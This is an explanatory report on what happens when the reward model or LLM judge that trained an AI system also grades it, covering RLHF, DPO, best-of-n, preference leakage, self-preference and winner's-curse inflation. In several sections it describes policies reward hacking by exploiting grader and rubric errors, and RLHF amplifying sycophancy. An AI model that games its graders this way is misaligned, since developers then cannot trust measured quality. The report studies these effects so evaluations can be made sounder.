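# Reward models as evaluators: when the model that trained a system also grades it

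## Reward models, judges and the jobs they do

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another AI system's outputs, giving higher scores to those that people are more likely to prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, translation systems and image generators towards qualities that no simple rule can check, such as helpfulness or a natural style. After training, they often use the same reward model, or a closely related one, to evaluate the new system. This is cheap and convenient, but it is also worrying because training has already pushed the system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

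In this report, the policy is the model being trained, whose outputs are scored. A grader is any model that scores or ranks outputs, such as a reward model or a general-purpose language model that a developer has prompted to compare two answers.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. In an example from *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on training language models, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer describes Rayleigh scattering, the other attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff", and the annotator picks the first. Such judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

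To turn picks into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a gap of any size into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model scores answer a at 2.0 and answer b at 0.5. The gap is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that annotators will choose a over b about 82 times in 100. A gap of zero corresponds to an even split, and a gap of 3 to about 95 in 100.

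Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, because only the gap between them affects the prediction. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues note that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 2.0 is therefore informative only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

Training fits the reward model to the annotators' choices. For each comparison, the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example above, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose a and 1.70 if the annotator chose b, so the largest corrections come when the model scored the rejected answer far above the chosen one. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers often start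 it from the same fine-tuned language model as the policy. Lambert regards the Bradley-Terry form as a useful approximation of human preferences. It is only an approximation because it places all answers to a prompt on one scale, regardless of who is judging them.

### How a grader steers a policy

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

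E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, and E means the average over prompts and answers. The reference model π_ref is normally the policy as it stood before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy differs from that reference. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of writing the answer to the reference model's. The KL is zero when the two models behave identically, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes a difference between them.

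Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy trained without the penalty can end up producing only a handful of high-reward answers. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, treats the penalty as the main practical way to limit over-optimisation, which means continuing to train against a grader after real quality has levelled off or begun to fall.

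The objective has an exact solution. The best policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A lower β gives the grader's scores more weight. For example, if the reference model writes each of the two earlier answers, with scores 2.0 and 0.5, half the time, the best policy writes answer a 82% of the time with β = 1 and 95% of the time with β = 0.5.

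Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs this solution backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward of an answer follows from the policy: it equals β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

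where y_w is the winning answer in a pair and y_l the losing one. Developers can now train the policy directly on pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The policy doubles as an implicit reward model.

DPO uses no outside grader when humans label the pairs of answers. But human labels are expensive, so developers often sample two answers and have a reward model or a prompted language model choose the better one. The policy then learns the grader's preferences through the labels, even though the grader's scores don't appear in the training loss.

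Best-of-n is simpler and does not change the policy's weights. The developer samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that a grader scores highest. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats the result as a new policy and shows that its KL divergence from the original is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n and its win rate against ordinary samples is at most n/(n + 1). These limits are 0.64 and 80% for n = 4, and 1.84 and 94% for n = 16.

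Earlier papers had treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues refuted this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, for which the true KL never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), however large n is. The win rate counts wins according to the grader that made the selection, and its ceiling follows mathematically from taking a maximum, whatever that grader measures. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the winning answers, a procedure called rejection sampling that Meta used for Llama 2 Chat.

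### Graders that write

The reward models described so far output only a number. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls them discriminative. Generative reward models produce text first, and the developer extracts the score from that text. One such model checks a mathematical solution step by step in writing, and the developer then uses the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" as the score.

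A generative grader doesn't need special training. The developer can prompt an existing language model to act as a judge, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. The prompt for MT-Bench, a 2023 chat benchmark, instructs the model to compare two answers to a user's question, ignore their order and length, explain the comparison briefly, and end by choosing one answer or declaring a tie.

A rubric grader checks an answer against each item in a list of weighted criteria. In the template from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a language model first writes criteria to suit the prompt. A judge then receives each criterion separately and marks it yes, part or no, and the weighted sum becomes the reward. For example, if "part" earns half the weight, an answer marked yes, part and no on criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2 scores 5 + 1.5 + 0 = 6.5 out of 10. The template also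 calls for criteria that a policy cannot easily satisfy through keyword stuffing or length.

All of these count as graders because a developer can use any of them for the same tasks. Each takes a prompt and one or more outputs and returns a score or a preference. The developer can use that result as a reward, to label pairs for DPO, to choose the winner in best-of-n, or to report evaluation results. A judge that only picks winners can still produce a win rate. Rule-based checkers, such as unit tests for code or a stored answer to a mathematics problem, are not graders in this sense because they test an output against a fixed specification.

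### How one model came to do both jobs

For years, researchers in translation and summarisation scored systems with BLEU and ROUGE, metrics that count the words and phrases an output shares with a human-written reference. But they trained those systems to predict the next word of the reference text. From about 2016, several groups removed this mismatch by using the metric itself as the reward, first in translation and soon afterwards in image captioning and summarisation. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that policies then learned to produce disfluent text that scored well. Researchers responded with metrics that compare meaning instead of words, which reduced the problem considerably. One of these, the learned metric BLEURT, appeared in 2020, went through the translation field's shared evaluation of metrics, and had been tested as a training reward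 by 2021.

Reward models moved from training into measurement. Beirami and colleagues write that training methods are customarily compared by plotting expected reward, or win rate, against KL, treating the grader's output as a measure of quality. Prompted judges were used for both training and measurement almost at once. MT-Bench used GPT-4 to evaluate chatbots in 2023. That same year AlpacaFarm, a simulator of RLHF, used a judge's verdicts in place of human feedback, as *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) recounts in its review of earlier work. Lambert attributes the spread of judges into training partly to their success in evaluation, which led many developers to use them instead of reward models to create preference data.

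*Rubricon* (2026) uses one model in both roles. It trains Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, on 1,204 prompts from the medical benchmark HealthBench and tests it on 500 others. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, checks the answers in both stages, using machine-generated rubrics during training and physician-written criteria during testing. The new prompts and criteria are a real safeguard, but the same model still decides whether an answer meets a criterion.

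This arrangement is attractive because there is so much to grade. With three answers to each of 500 prompts, every saved version of the policy under test produces 1,500 answers, and each answer must be judged on each of its criteria. Few projects could pay physicians to do that repeatedly. Lambert notes that judges are cheaper to set up than trained reward models. A discriminative reward model is quick to run because it returns a number without generating text, while Liu and colleagues warn that generative graders usually take longer. With either kind of grader, a team that has already built one into its training system can score a finished policy at little extra cost.

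Reuse saves resources, but a better reason for it is that a company's reward model may encode when its chatbot should refuse a request or what it should treat as offensive. These judgements depend on the product and the company's own rules, and Gehrmann argues that such reward models therefore transfer poorly from one organisation to another. Because the reward model was trained on examples of those rules and public metrics were not, it may be the automatic grader best suited to checking whether the policy follows the team's preferences.

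Gehrmann is concerned that research on metrics and research on reward models have developed separately while solving the same problem. He collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and classified the works they cite by words such as "metric", "reward" and "judge" in titles and abstracts. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to another, whereas almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers stayed within that field. This method misses papers on metrics that don't use the word "metric" in their title or abstract, and Gehrmann urges caution about the exact figures, though samples of 100 and 200 papers gave similar trends.

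He adds two small experiments to show that the separation has a drawback. CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, picked the better of two English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time on the hard part of a reward-model benchmark, against 80% for the far larger GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better on translation into English, scoring 71% from German and 77% from Chinese, against 59% for CometKiwi on both. The other experiment involved judging whether an article supports its summary. A metric trained on examples of that task had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, against 0.50 for the best prompted language model. The older tools are clearly useful, at least on the tasks they were designed for.

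Gehrmann concludes from this that the two fields should share methods, training data practices and ways of testing graders. He does not propose merging them, and he argues that neither tool can replace the other. He bases this on Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. A grader may track human preferences well on ordinary outputs but diverge from them on rare ones, and a field that trains and evaluates against the same few standards risks improving only on those standards. His two experiments support sharing methods, but neither trains a policy, so his case for keeping the two jobs apart rests on the general argument and the earlier work he cites.

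## What counts as overlap between the training grader and the evaluation grader

The training grader is the grader whose scores shaped the policy, through its weights, its training data or the selection of its outputs. The evaluation grader is the one whose scores the developer reports as the policy's quality. Overlap is any dependence between the two beyond the fact that both track real quality. The most obvious case is one model doing both jobs, but two models with different names can also overlap, if they learned from the same comparisons or one learned from the other.

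### Metric interference

The clearest formal treatment comes from machine translation. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, start from an ordinary evaluation, where a metric M estimates the quality of a system's output:

q̂ = M(x, h(x), r)

Here x is the source text, h(x) is the system's translation and r is a human reference translation, which some metrics do without. Metric interference occurs when a metric has also influenced the output:

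q̂ = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

M′ may be M itself or a metric that is spuriously correlated with it. Any two good metrics correlate because both give high scores to good translations, and that agreement is harmless. The correlation is spurious, and a problem, when their scores also agree because of features that don't make a translation better.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, provide a way to write this down. Once graders are on a common scale, each one's score for an answer a to a prompt x is

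score = q(x, a) + b(x) + e(x, a)

where q is real quality, b is an offset that the grader applies to every answer to that prompt, and e is its error on this particular answer. The offset cannot change which answer wins. Overlap, in these terms, is dependence between the training grader's e and the evaluation grader's e.

Two graders' scores can correlate because the graders share errors or because both are accurate, so correlation alone doesn't establish overlap. Suppose real quality has a variance of 1, each grader's error also has a variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated to quality. If the two graders' errors are independent, their scores have a correlation of 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the scores have a correlation of 0.75. But two more accurate graders, with independent errors of variance 1/3, would also reach 0.75. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that any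 error shared by all the graders could be relabelled as quality without changing any scores. Detecting such an error requires an outside standard, such as human judgement or an exact check. Without one, a developer can only look at how the graders were made and judge how likely they are to share errors.

Pombal and colleagues call interference direct when a metric is used to choose among finished outputs at test time. Examples are best-of-n and minimum Bayes risk decoding, a translation method that generates a pool of candidates and keeps the one that a metric rates as most similar, on average, to the others. Interference is indirect when the metric shapes the policy's weights θ, so that the score becomes M(x, h(x; θ(M)), r). This happens in RLHF and DPO on machine-labelled pairs, and when a metric is used to filter training data. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort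 scores more, and it did in their translation experiments.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, illustrate the extreme case with BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results by keywords. If BM25's top ten documents were defined as the relevant ones, BM25 would earn a perfect score for its top ten. They also simulated a realistic version by using Umbrela, a language-model judge of relevance, to re-rank the results of 60 search systems from TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign. The re-ranking improved the results according to human assessors. When Umbrela also did the evaluation, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure of ranking quality, but the same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

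The re-ranking had therefore both improved real quality and inflated the score. Inflation is the part of a measured gain that exceeds the gain in real quality. Overlap creates a risk of inflation, but it does not show that a policy failed to improve, or even that its score is too high.

### From the same model to a shared ancestor

Language-model developers face a similar problem when one model writes training data and a related model evaluates the result. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, consider a generator M_G, a student model that trains on the generator's answers, and a judge M_J that scores the student. Preference leakage occurs when a relation between generator and judge inflates the student's score:

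E[S_J(y) | M_G related to M_J] > E[S_J′(y) | M_G unrelated to M_J′]

S_J(y) is the judge's score for the student's answer y, and J′ is an unrelated judge of comparable ability. The proposed mechanism is that the student learns the generator's style, format and wording, which the related judge then rewards. Preference leakage requires a score that is too high, while metric interference requires only an influence on the outputs. The inequality as written would also hold if J gave higher scores than J′ in general, so the experiments compare the win rates that two judges give each other's students.

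Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a generator and a judge can be related. They may be the same model. One may inherit from the other, either by being fine-tuned from it or by training on its outputs. Or they may belong to the same model family, with a common architecture and largely the same pretraining data. A generator that only writes answers is not a grader, but the same three relations can hold between a training grader and an evaluation grader.

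Overlap is closest when the same model grades both training and evaluation. Using new prompts and criteria, like those in *Rubricon*, does not remove the model's habits of judgement. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen model on medical questions with five different judges, then scored them all on HealthBench with one of those judges, GPT-4o-mini. The copy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest among the copies trained with a single judge, at 0.339, but the one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 0.338. A policy trained with a combination of those two judges scored 0.364. GPT-4o-mini was therefore grading one policy it had trained alone, another it had helped to train, and a DeepSeek-trained copy in whose training it had no known part. Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and regraded the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from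 another family. The rankings stayed similar, with the combination still first.

Two reward models trained on the same preference data have different weights but share annotators, prompts and mislabelled pairs. Distillation creates a tighter link in some respects. A developer might train a small, fast reward model on a large judge's verdicts, use the small model to train a system, and then report the large judge's scores for that system. The small model is trained to reproduce the large judge's verdicts, including the wrong ones. In Li and colleagues' experiments, inheritance produced almost as much bias as using the same model twice, and both produced far more than belonging to the same model family. Distillation may therefore rank above shared data as a form of overlap, although those experiments did not test shared preference data separately.

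Family overlap is easy to miss when the evaluation grader is larger than the training grader and took no part in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge and evaluated the policies with GPT-OSS-120B, which it calls an external grader. That description fits the policies trained with Qwen better, because the other training judge belongs to the same family as the evaluation grader. Translation metrics have families too. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used KIWI22 only to select translations and reported results from other metrics, with human ratings for English to Japanese. This removed the closest overlap, but one of the reported metrics, COMET22, belongs to the same line of metrics as KIWI22. The human ratings and the simple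 word-matching metrics are more independent of KIWI22.

Graders from different developers can still overlap if they apply the same rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of error. A grader may wrongly decide that an answer meets a criterion, and a better grader can catch this. But if the rubric leaves out something important, every grader that follows it faithfully will miss it.

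One study tested a medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, judged its answers against those of the untrained model. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and the trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. An evaluation that replaced the grader but kept the rubrics would have missed these declines.

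The most distant kind of overlap comes from synthetic data. If two companies separately train reward models on labels from the same third model, both reward models may learn that model's mistakes, even though neither is derived from the other. This is difficult to rule out because, as Li and colleagues point out, most developers do not disclose their training data. Dietz and colleagues warn that even reserving one model family for evaluation may not remove the bias, since different families learn from overlapping text.

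Graders can also share errors without a common ancestor, for example if two unconnected groups of annotators both favoured long answers. The definition covers this case because it is based on shared errors rather than ancestry, but even a complete record of how the graders were made might not reveal the overlap.

### Contamination, overfitting, over-optimisation and self-preference

Test-set contamination occurs when a policy's training data includes the test questions or their answers. It can raise scores under any grading method, including an exact answer key, and new questions usually expose it. New questions do not remove grader overlap, because a policy that has learned to write in a way its grader scores highly can do so on those questions too.

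In ordinary overfitting, a policy does well on the prompts it trained on and worse on new ones, even when the same grader scores both. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) checked for this separately from grader overlap. The researchers improved the instructions of an AI agent that answers questions with cited sources, using language-model judges for the reward. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.767, so the gain extended beyond the tasks used for optimisation, but the judges' own errors could still have produced it. The researchers therefore rescored 12 held-out tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different family, and found a gain of 0.129, against 0.069 from the original judges on the same tasks. On this small sample, there was no sign that using the same judges to guide and measure the improvement had inflated it.

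Over-optimisation involves only the policy and its training grader, so it can occur without overlap, but overlap can conceal it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of models judged a policy's solutions to mathematics problems, and their combined verdict served as the reward. Late in training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers could see the decline because they measured accuracy against an answer key. If they had used the group's verdicts to report progress, the run would have looked like a steady improvement.

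A judge's preference for its own writing concerns the relation between the judge and the author of a text. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define self-preference bias as a systematic and unjustified tendency of judges to favour their own outputs. A judge may have good reason to prefer its own answer, or may be lenient towards everyone, so they look only at criteria that an answer fails and count how often the judge marks them as met. The measure is a ratio:

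(rate of false passes for the judge's own answers) / (average rate for unrelated models' answers)

The ratio compares how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures with how often it wrongly passes other models' failures. If those rates are 30% and 20%, the ratio is 1.5, and if both are 30%, it is 1. An accurate judge can still have a high ratio. On a coding benchmark where unit tests determined whether each criterion was met, GPT-5 judged 97% of criteria correctly but had a ratio of about 20.

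This bias can favour a policy that no grader has trained. If a developer fine-tunes a Qwen model and evaluates it with the original, the untrained version also benefits from self-preference. A constant bias would cancel out when the developer compares the model before and after training, but it would still distort a comparison with a competitor's model. Overlap can distort the before-and-after comparison too, because training moves the policy towards whatever the grader rewards. Preference leakage falls between self-preference and this training effect, because the judge favours a student that learned from the judge or its relative, although the judges in Li and colleagues' tests could not reliably recognise their students' answers.

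### Four hard cases

If a developer uses a judge to choose which checkpoint to release and then reports that judge's score, there is overlap even if training used a different grader, because the judge's errors helped decide which checkpoint was released. This is best-of-n applied to whole models. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and the judge's errors in their average scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will then be about 1.5 points too high on average. The real effect is usually smaller because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes the luck of the original sample, but not any general bias in the judge's scores.

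Using the evaluation grader to choose a training setting raises the same issue. In one of their medical experiments, Liu and colleagues trained with judges from Google and DeepSeek and excluded answers on which the two disagreed strongly. They chose the cutoff for disagreement by comparing five options on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, where scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.330. GPT-4o-mini, the evaluation grader, supplied no rewards for these policies, but it influenced the final result through this choice. The prompts also came from the set used for the reported results, which is a separate problem. For science questions, the researchers avoided both problems by tuning on one half of a benchmark with known answers and reporting results on the other half.

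Using the training grader to choose a checkpoint is even riskier. In Mahmoud and colleagues' four main runs, the training grader's score always peaked at or near the end of training, but in the two runs with a weak grader, a panel of outside judges found that quality had peaked around the middle.

Running DPO on pairs labelled by the benchmark's judge is same-model overlap, but the interference is indirect because the judge's preferences reach the policy through the labels. Li and colleagues found much less bias in this setting than when students trained directly on the generator's answers. One plausible reason is that the student had written both answers, so the judge could pass on its preferences only by choosing between them. The overlap is just as close in both settings, even if DPO produces less inflation.

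Two reward models trained on the same public dataset overlap only in part. In a simple version of Afrin and Shihab's model, the training grader's error is c + u₁ and the evaluation grader's is c + u₂. The shared part c comes from the data and anything else the models have in common, while u₁ and u₂ are independent. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this arrangement, found evidence of both parts. Training a policy on one reward model could fail to raise its score on another trained on the same data, so the second model was a useful check. But some errors appeared in every reward model, and a policy could exploit those undetected. Reward models from different pretraining runs also worked better in combination than those that differed only in fine-tuning, which suggests that a common starting model adds to the shared error. Training each model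 on a different half of the dataset would prevent them from learning the same mislabelled pairs, but both could still learn the same annotators' habits.

*The same people label the training data and judge the final policy.* This is not strictly overlap between graders, because people are not models, but it can create the same problem, depending on what the developer means by quality. If a company wants its chatbot to follow the judgement of its own policy specialists, their verdict is the standard, and using them twice introduces no error by itself. If the raters stand in for patients, readers or the public, their blind spots can affect both the reward model and the final evaluation. Gehrmann notes that raters' culture and experience can change their preferences drastically, and cites evidence that reinforcement learning may produce errors that are increasingly hard for people to detect.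 New raters with the same background and instructions would remove individual quirks but leave most of the problem. Raters with different expertise, or more time to check the facts, would provide a more independent test.

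## Why a reused grader overstates improvement

The concern about reusing a grader rests on a short argument:

1. A grader's score for an answer is the answer's real quality plus an error.
2. Optimising a policy for high scores favours good answers, but it also favours answers with large positive errors.
3. If the same grader then evaluates the policy, its scores contain those errors again.
4. The gain it reports is therefore larger than the gain in real quality.

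Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. The winner of an auction has often overestimated the item's value, and the option that looks best among many is often one whose value was overestimated. The problem is also common outside AI. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reviewed 55 papers from *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. All but two estimated the gains with a predictive model, a method that tends to overstate them when the same model also guided the decisions.

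### The size of the effect in an idealised model

Consider all the answers that the reference model might write to one prompt. Each has a real quality Q. The training grader scores it as R and the evaluation grader as J:

R = Q + E and J = Q + E′

E and E′ are the two graders' errors. Suppose that quality and both errors are normally distributed, and that the errors are unrelated to quality. The standard deviations of quality and the two errors are σ_Q, σ_E and σ_E′, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. ρ is 0 when the graders' errors are unrelated, and 1 when the same grader trains and evaluates the system, because E and E′ are then identical.

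The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(R/β). For normally distributed scores, this raises the average of R by Var(R)/β and leaves the spread unchanged. Any other quantity X splits into a part that moves in proportion to R, with slope Cov(X, R)/Var(R), and a remainder unrelated to R. Training moves the first part and leaves the remainder alone, so the average of X shifts by

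[Cov(X, R)/Var(R)] × [Var(R)/β] = Cov(X, R)/β

Putting Q and J in place of X gives the two gains:

real gain = σ_Q²/β

measured gain = (σ_Q² + ρσ_Eσ_E′)/β

measured gain / real gain = 1 + ρσ_Eσ_E′/σ_Q²

For a reused grader, the ratio is 1 + σ_E²/σ_Q². It does not depend on the penalty β, so in this model training harder increases the real gain and the inflation in the same proportion.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that the covariance rule also holds approximately for non-normal distributions when the optimisation is weak. They use it to show that training makes a model more likely, at least at first, to endorse a user's false belief if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than answers that correct the user.

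Best-of-n gives the same ratio. Suppose all three standard deviations are 1 and the developer keeps the highest-scoring of 16 answers. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77 (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). Quality and error each contribute a variance of 1 to the scores R, so R has a standard deviation of √2 and the winner's average score is 1.77 × √2, or 2.50. Half of that average comes from quality, because quality accounts for half of the variance in R.

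The real gain is therefore 1.25, but the training grader measures 2.50. If an evaluation grader's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the training grader's, it measures 1.87. If its errors are independent, it measures the correct gain of 1.25, because its errors, though just as large, were not favoured by the selection and so average out. A perfect training grader would have produced a real gain of 1.77. The training grader's errors therefore reduce the real gain and also inflate the measured gain.

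Geneticists use the same arithmetic in the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will keep. Hu and Tang tested a version of it on language models. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, chose the best of several rewrites on a small set of questions with known answers, and checked the winner on other questions. Given the amount of noise in the data, the normal model predicted what share of the winner's apparent advantage would survive, with an average error of 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1. It overestimated this share when a few rewrites were disastrous. The noise in these experiments came from the small number of questions, not from a grader's judgement, so the test supports the arithmetic of selection but does not measure the size of graders' errors.

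### How the wrong system can win

Inflation matters most when a developer compares its own system with someone else's. Suppose two developers train systems A and B with different graders whose errors are independent, and all standard deviations are again 1. A's developer uses β = 1, which gives a real gain of 1.0, and B's developer uses β = 2/3, which gives 1.5.

| Evaluation grader | Reported gain of A | Reported gain of B | Apparent winner |
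|---|---|---|---|
| A's training grader | 2.0 | 1.5 | A |
| B's training grader | 1.0 | 3.0 | B |
| A grader unrelated to either | 1.0 | 1.5 | B |

A's grader scores A's gain at twice its real size but scores B's gain correctly, because nothing in B's training favoured that grader's errors. As a result, it ranks A ahead by 0.5 when B is actually better by 0.5. With these variances, A scores higher than B on A's grader whenever A's real gain is more than half of B's. B's grader ranks the two systems correctly but shows B ahead by 2.0 instead of 0.5.

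If both developers had trained with A's grader, its scores would have doubled both gains and kept their order. In this model, a reused grader can therefore rank policies that were all trained on it, even though it exaggerates their differences. But its scores are biased against a system that was trained on something else.

### Why fresh prompts do not remove the inflation

The usual protection against a misleading score is to test on data not used in training, which works when the problem lies in the data. In Hu and Tang's self-rewriting models, when only 16 questions were used to choose between rewrites, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on held-out ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by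 about 6 points. New questions helped even with the same answer key because the instructions had benefited from a lucky set of questions.

A grader's error is part of its scoring function, so it persists on new prompts. Suppose a reward model gives half a point too much to any answer with bullet points. A policy trained on it learns to write bullet points, including on new prompts, and gets the extra half point each time. In the best-of-16 example, the developer draws 16 new answers to each new prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, which is again partly due to the grader's error, so the average inflation is again 1.25. Using ten times as many prompts would narrow the confidence interval but leave it centred on 2.50.

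Lambert concludes in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that over-optimisation is a problem of measurement, not generalisation. Unlike in overfitting, the reward model's scores rise on held-out data too, because the policy really has become better at earning them.

Fresh prompts remove some of a grader's error. If a reward model overrates one particular answer for no reason that applies elsewhere, a policy can memorise that answer but gains nothing from it on other prompts. After training, only errors that follow a pattern carry over to new prompts. Fresh prompts don't remove one-off errors from best-of-n, because the grader scores every new answer and can overrate any of them. A judge whose verdict changes from one run to the next also adds random error. A developer can remove that error from the winner's score by running the judge on the winner again, but this doesn't remove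 a preference that the judge shows every time.

Bastani and colleagues give an example from a simulated programme that places refugees in cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no placement rule could beat random assignment. The same predictive model chose the placements and estimated their benefit. Its estimated employment gains of around 60% were entirely spurious, yet they fell within the 22% to 75% that earlier research had reported for real programmes.

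Researchers often defend such estimates by splitting the data, so that one model chooses the placements and a second, trained on separate records, evaluates them. Bastani and colleagues show that this can fail even when the models are accurate on held-out data. Splitting removes the shared errors that come from using one sample, but both models can still have the same bias if they simplify the world in the same way. In the idealised model, ρ is then below 1 but well above 0.

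### Small errors and constant errors

A reused grader overstates improvement only slightly when its errors are small. If its error is one third as large as the spread in quality, it overstates the gain by 11%. That would rarely matter for a large improvement, but it could reverse a close comparison.

But graders can look better at selecting answers than they are, because selection depends on differences between answers to the *same* prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores with reference labels on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the overall agreement came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were poor, which does not help in choosing between those answers.

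In the idealised model, the inflation ratio for a reused grader equals 1/r², where r is the correlation between score and quality within a prompt. A correlation of 0.95 gives a ratio of 1.11, and 0.71 gives 2. Landesberg's overall correlation would give 4.5, and the within-prompt correlation would give about 14. The ratio of 14 is not a realistic forecast, because the reference labels are noisy and the judge used only about 20 different scores. Still, the gap between 4.5 and 14 shows how much the ratio depends on using the right correlation.

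Some errors do not inflate the gain. A constant bias cancels out, and so does an offset that is equal for all answers to one prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that such an offset also leaves the best policy under a KL penalty unchanged.

A grader's consistent preference for a feature can inflate the measured gain if training makes that feature more common. Suppose a grader adds one point to long answers. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 70%, this preference adds half a point to the measured gain in average score, even though the grader's rule never changed.

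Reward errors can even help training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt and sort reward errors by their effect on real quality. Errors on answers that the policy almost never produces make little difference. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can help, because a policy may otherwise keep producing mediocre answers for a long time before it moves on to better ones.

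A grader error that helps the policy improve can still inflate the measured improvement. Suppose a policy writes a good answer, worth 1, 10% of the time, a mediocre answer, worth 0.5, 60% of the time, and a worthless one otherwise. Its average quality is 0.4, but if the grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the measured average is 0.1. If training leads the policy to write the good answer every time, the real gain is 0.6 and the measured gain is 0.9. The final score of 1 is correct, but the gain is overstated because the grader scored the policy too low before training.

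### Errors that depend on quality

The idealised model assumed that errors are unrelated to quality. Without that assumption, the inflation from a reused grader is

[σ_E² + Cov(E, Q)]/β

Reusing a grader does not guarantee an overstatement. If the grader exaggerates the difference between good and bad answers, the covariance is positive and the inflation grows. The covariance is negative when the grader understates that difference, and the inflation then shrinks or even changes sign. For example, a grader that measures every real difference at exactly half its size, with no other error, shows half of the real gain.

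A serious objection is that the reused grader reports the correct gain if its score is the best possible estimate of quality, meaning that answers with a score of 2 have an average quality of 2. The two terms in the brackets then cancel. In the best-of-16 example, the developer could achieve this by halving every score. The same answers would win, and the reported gain would fall from 2.50 to 1.25. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the general point that this form of Goodhart's law seems the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics provides the correction.

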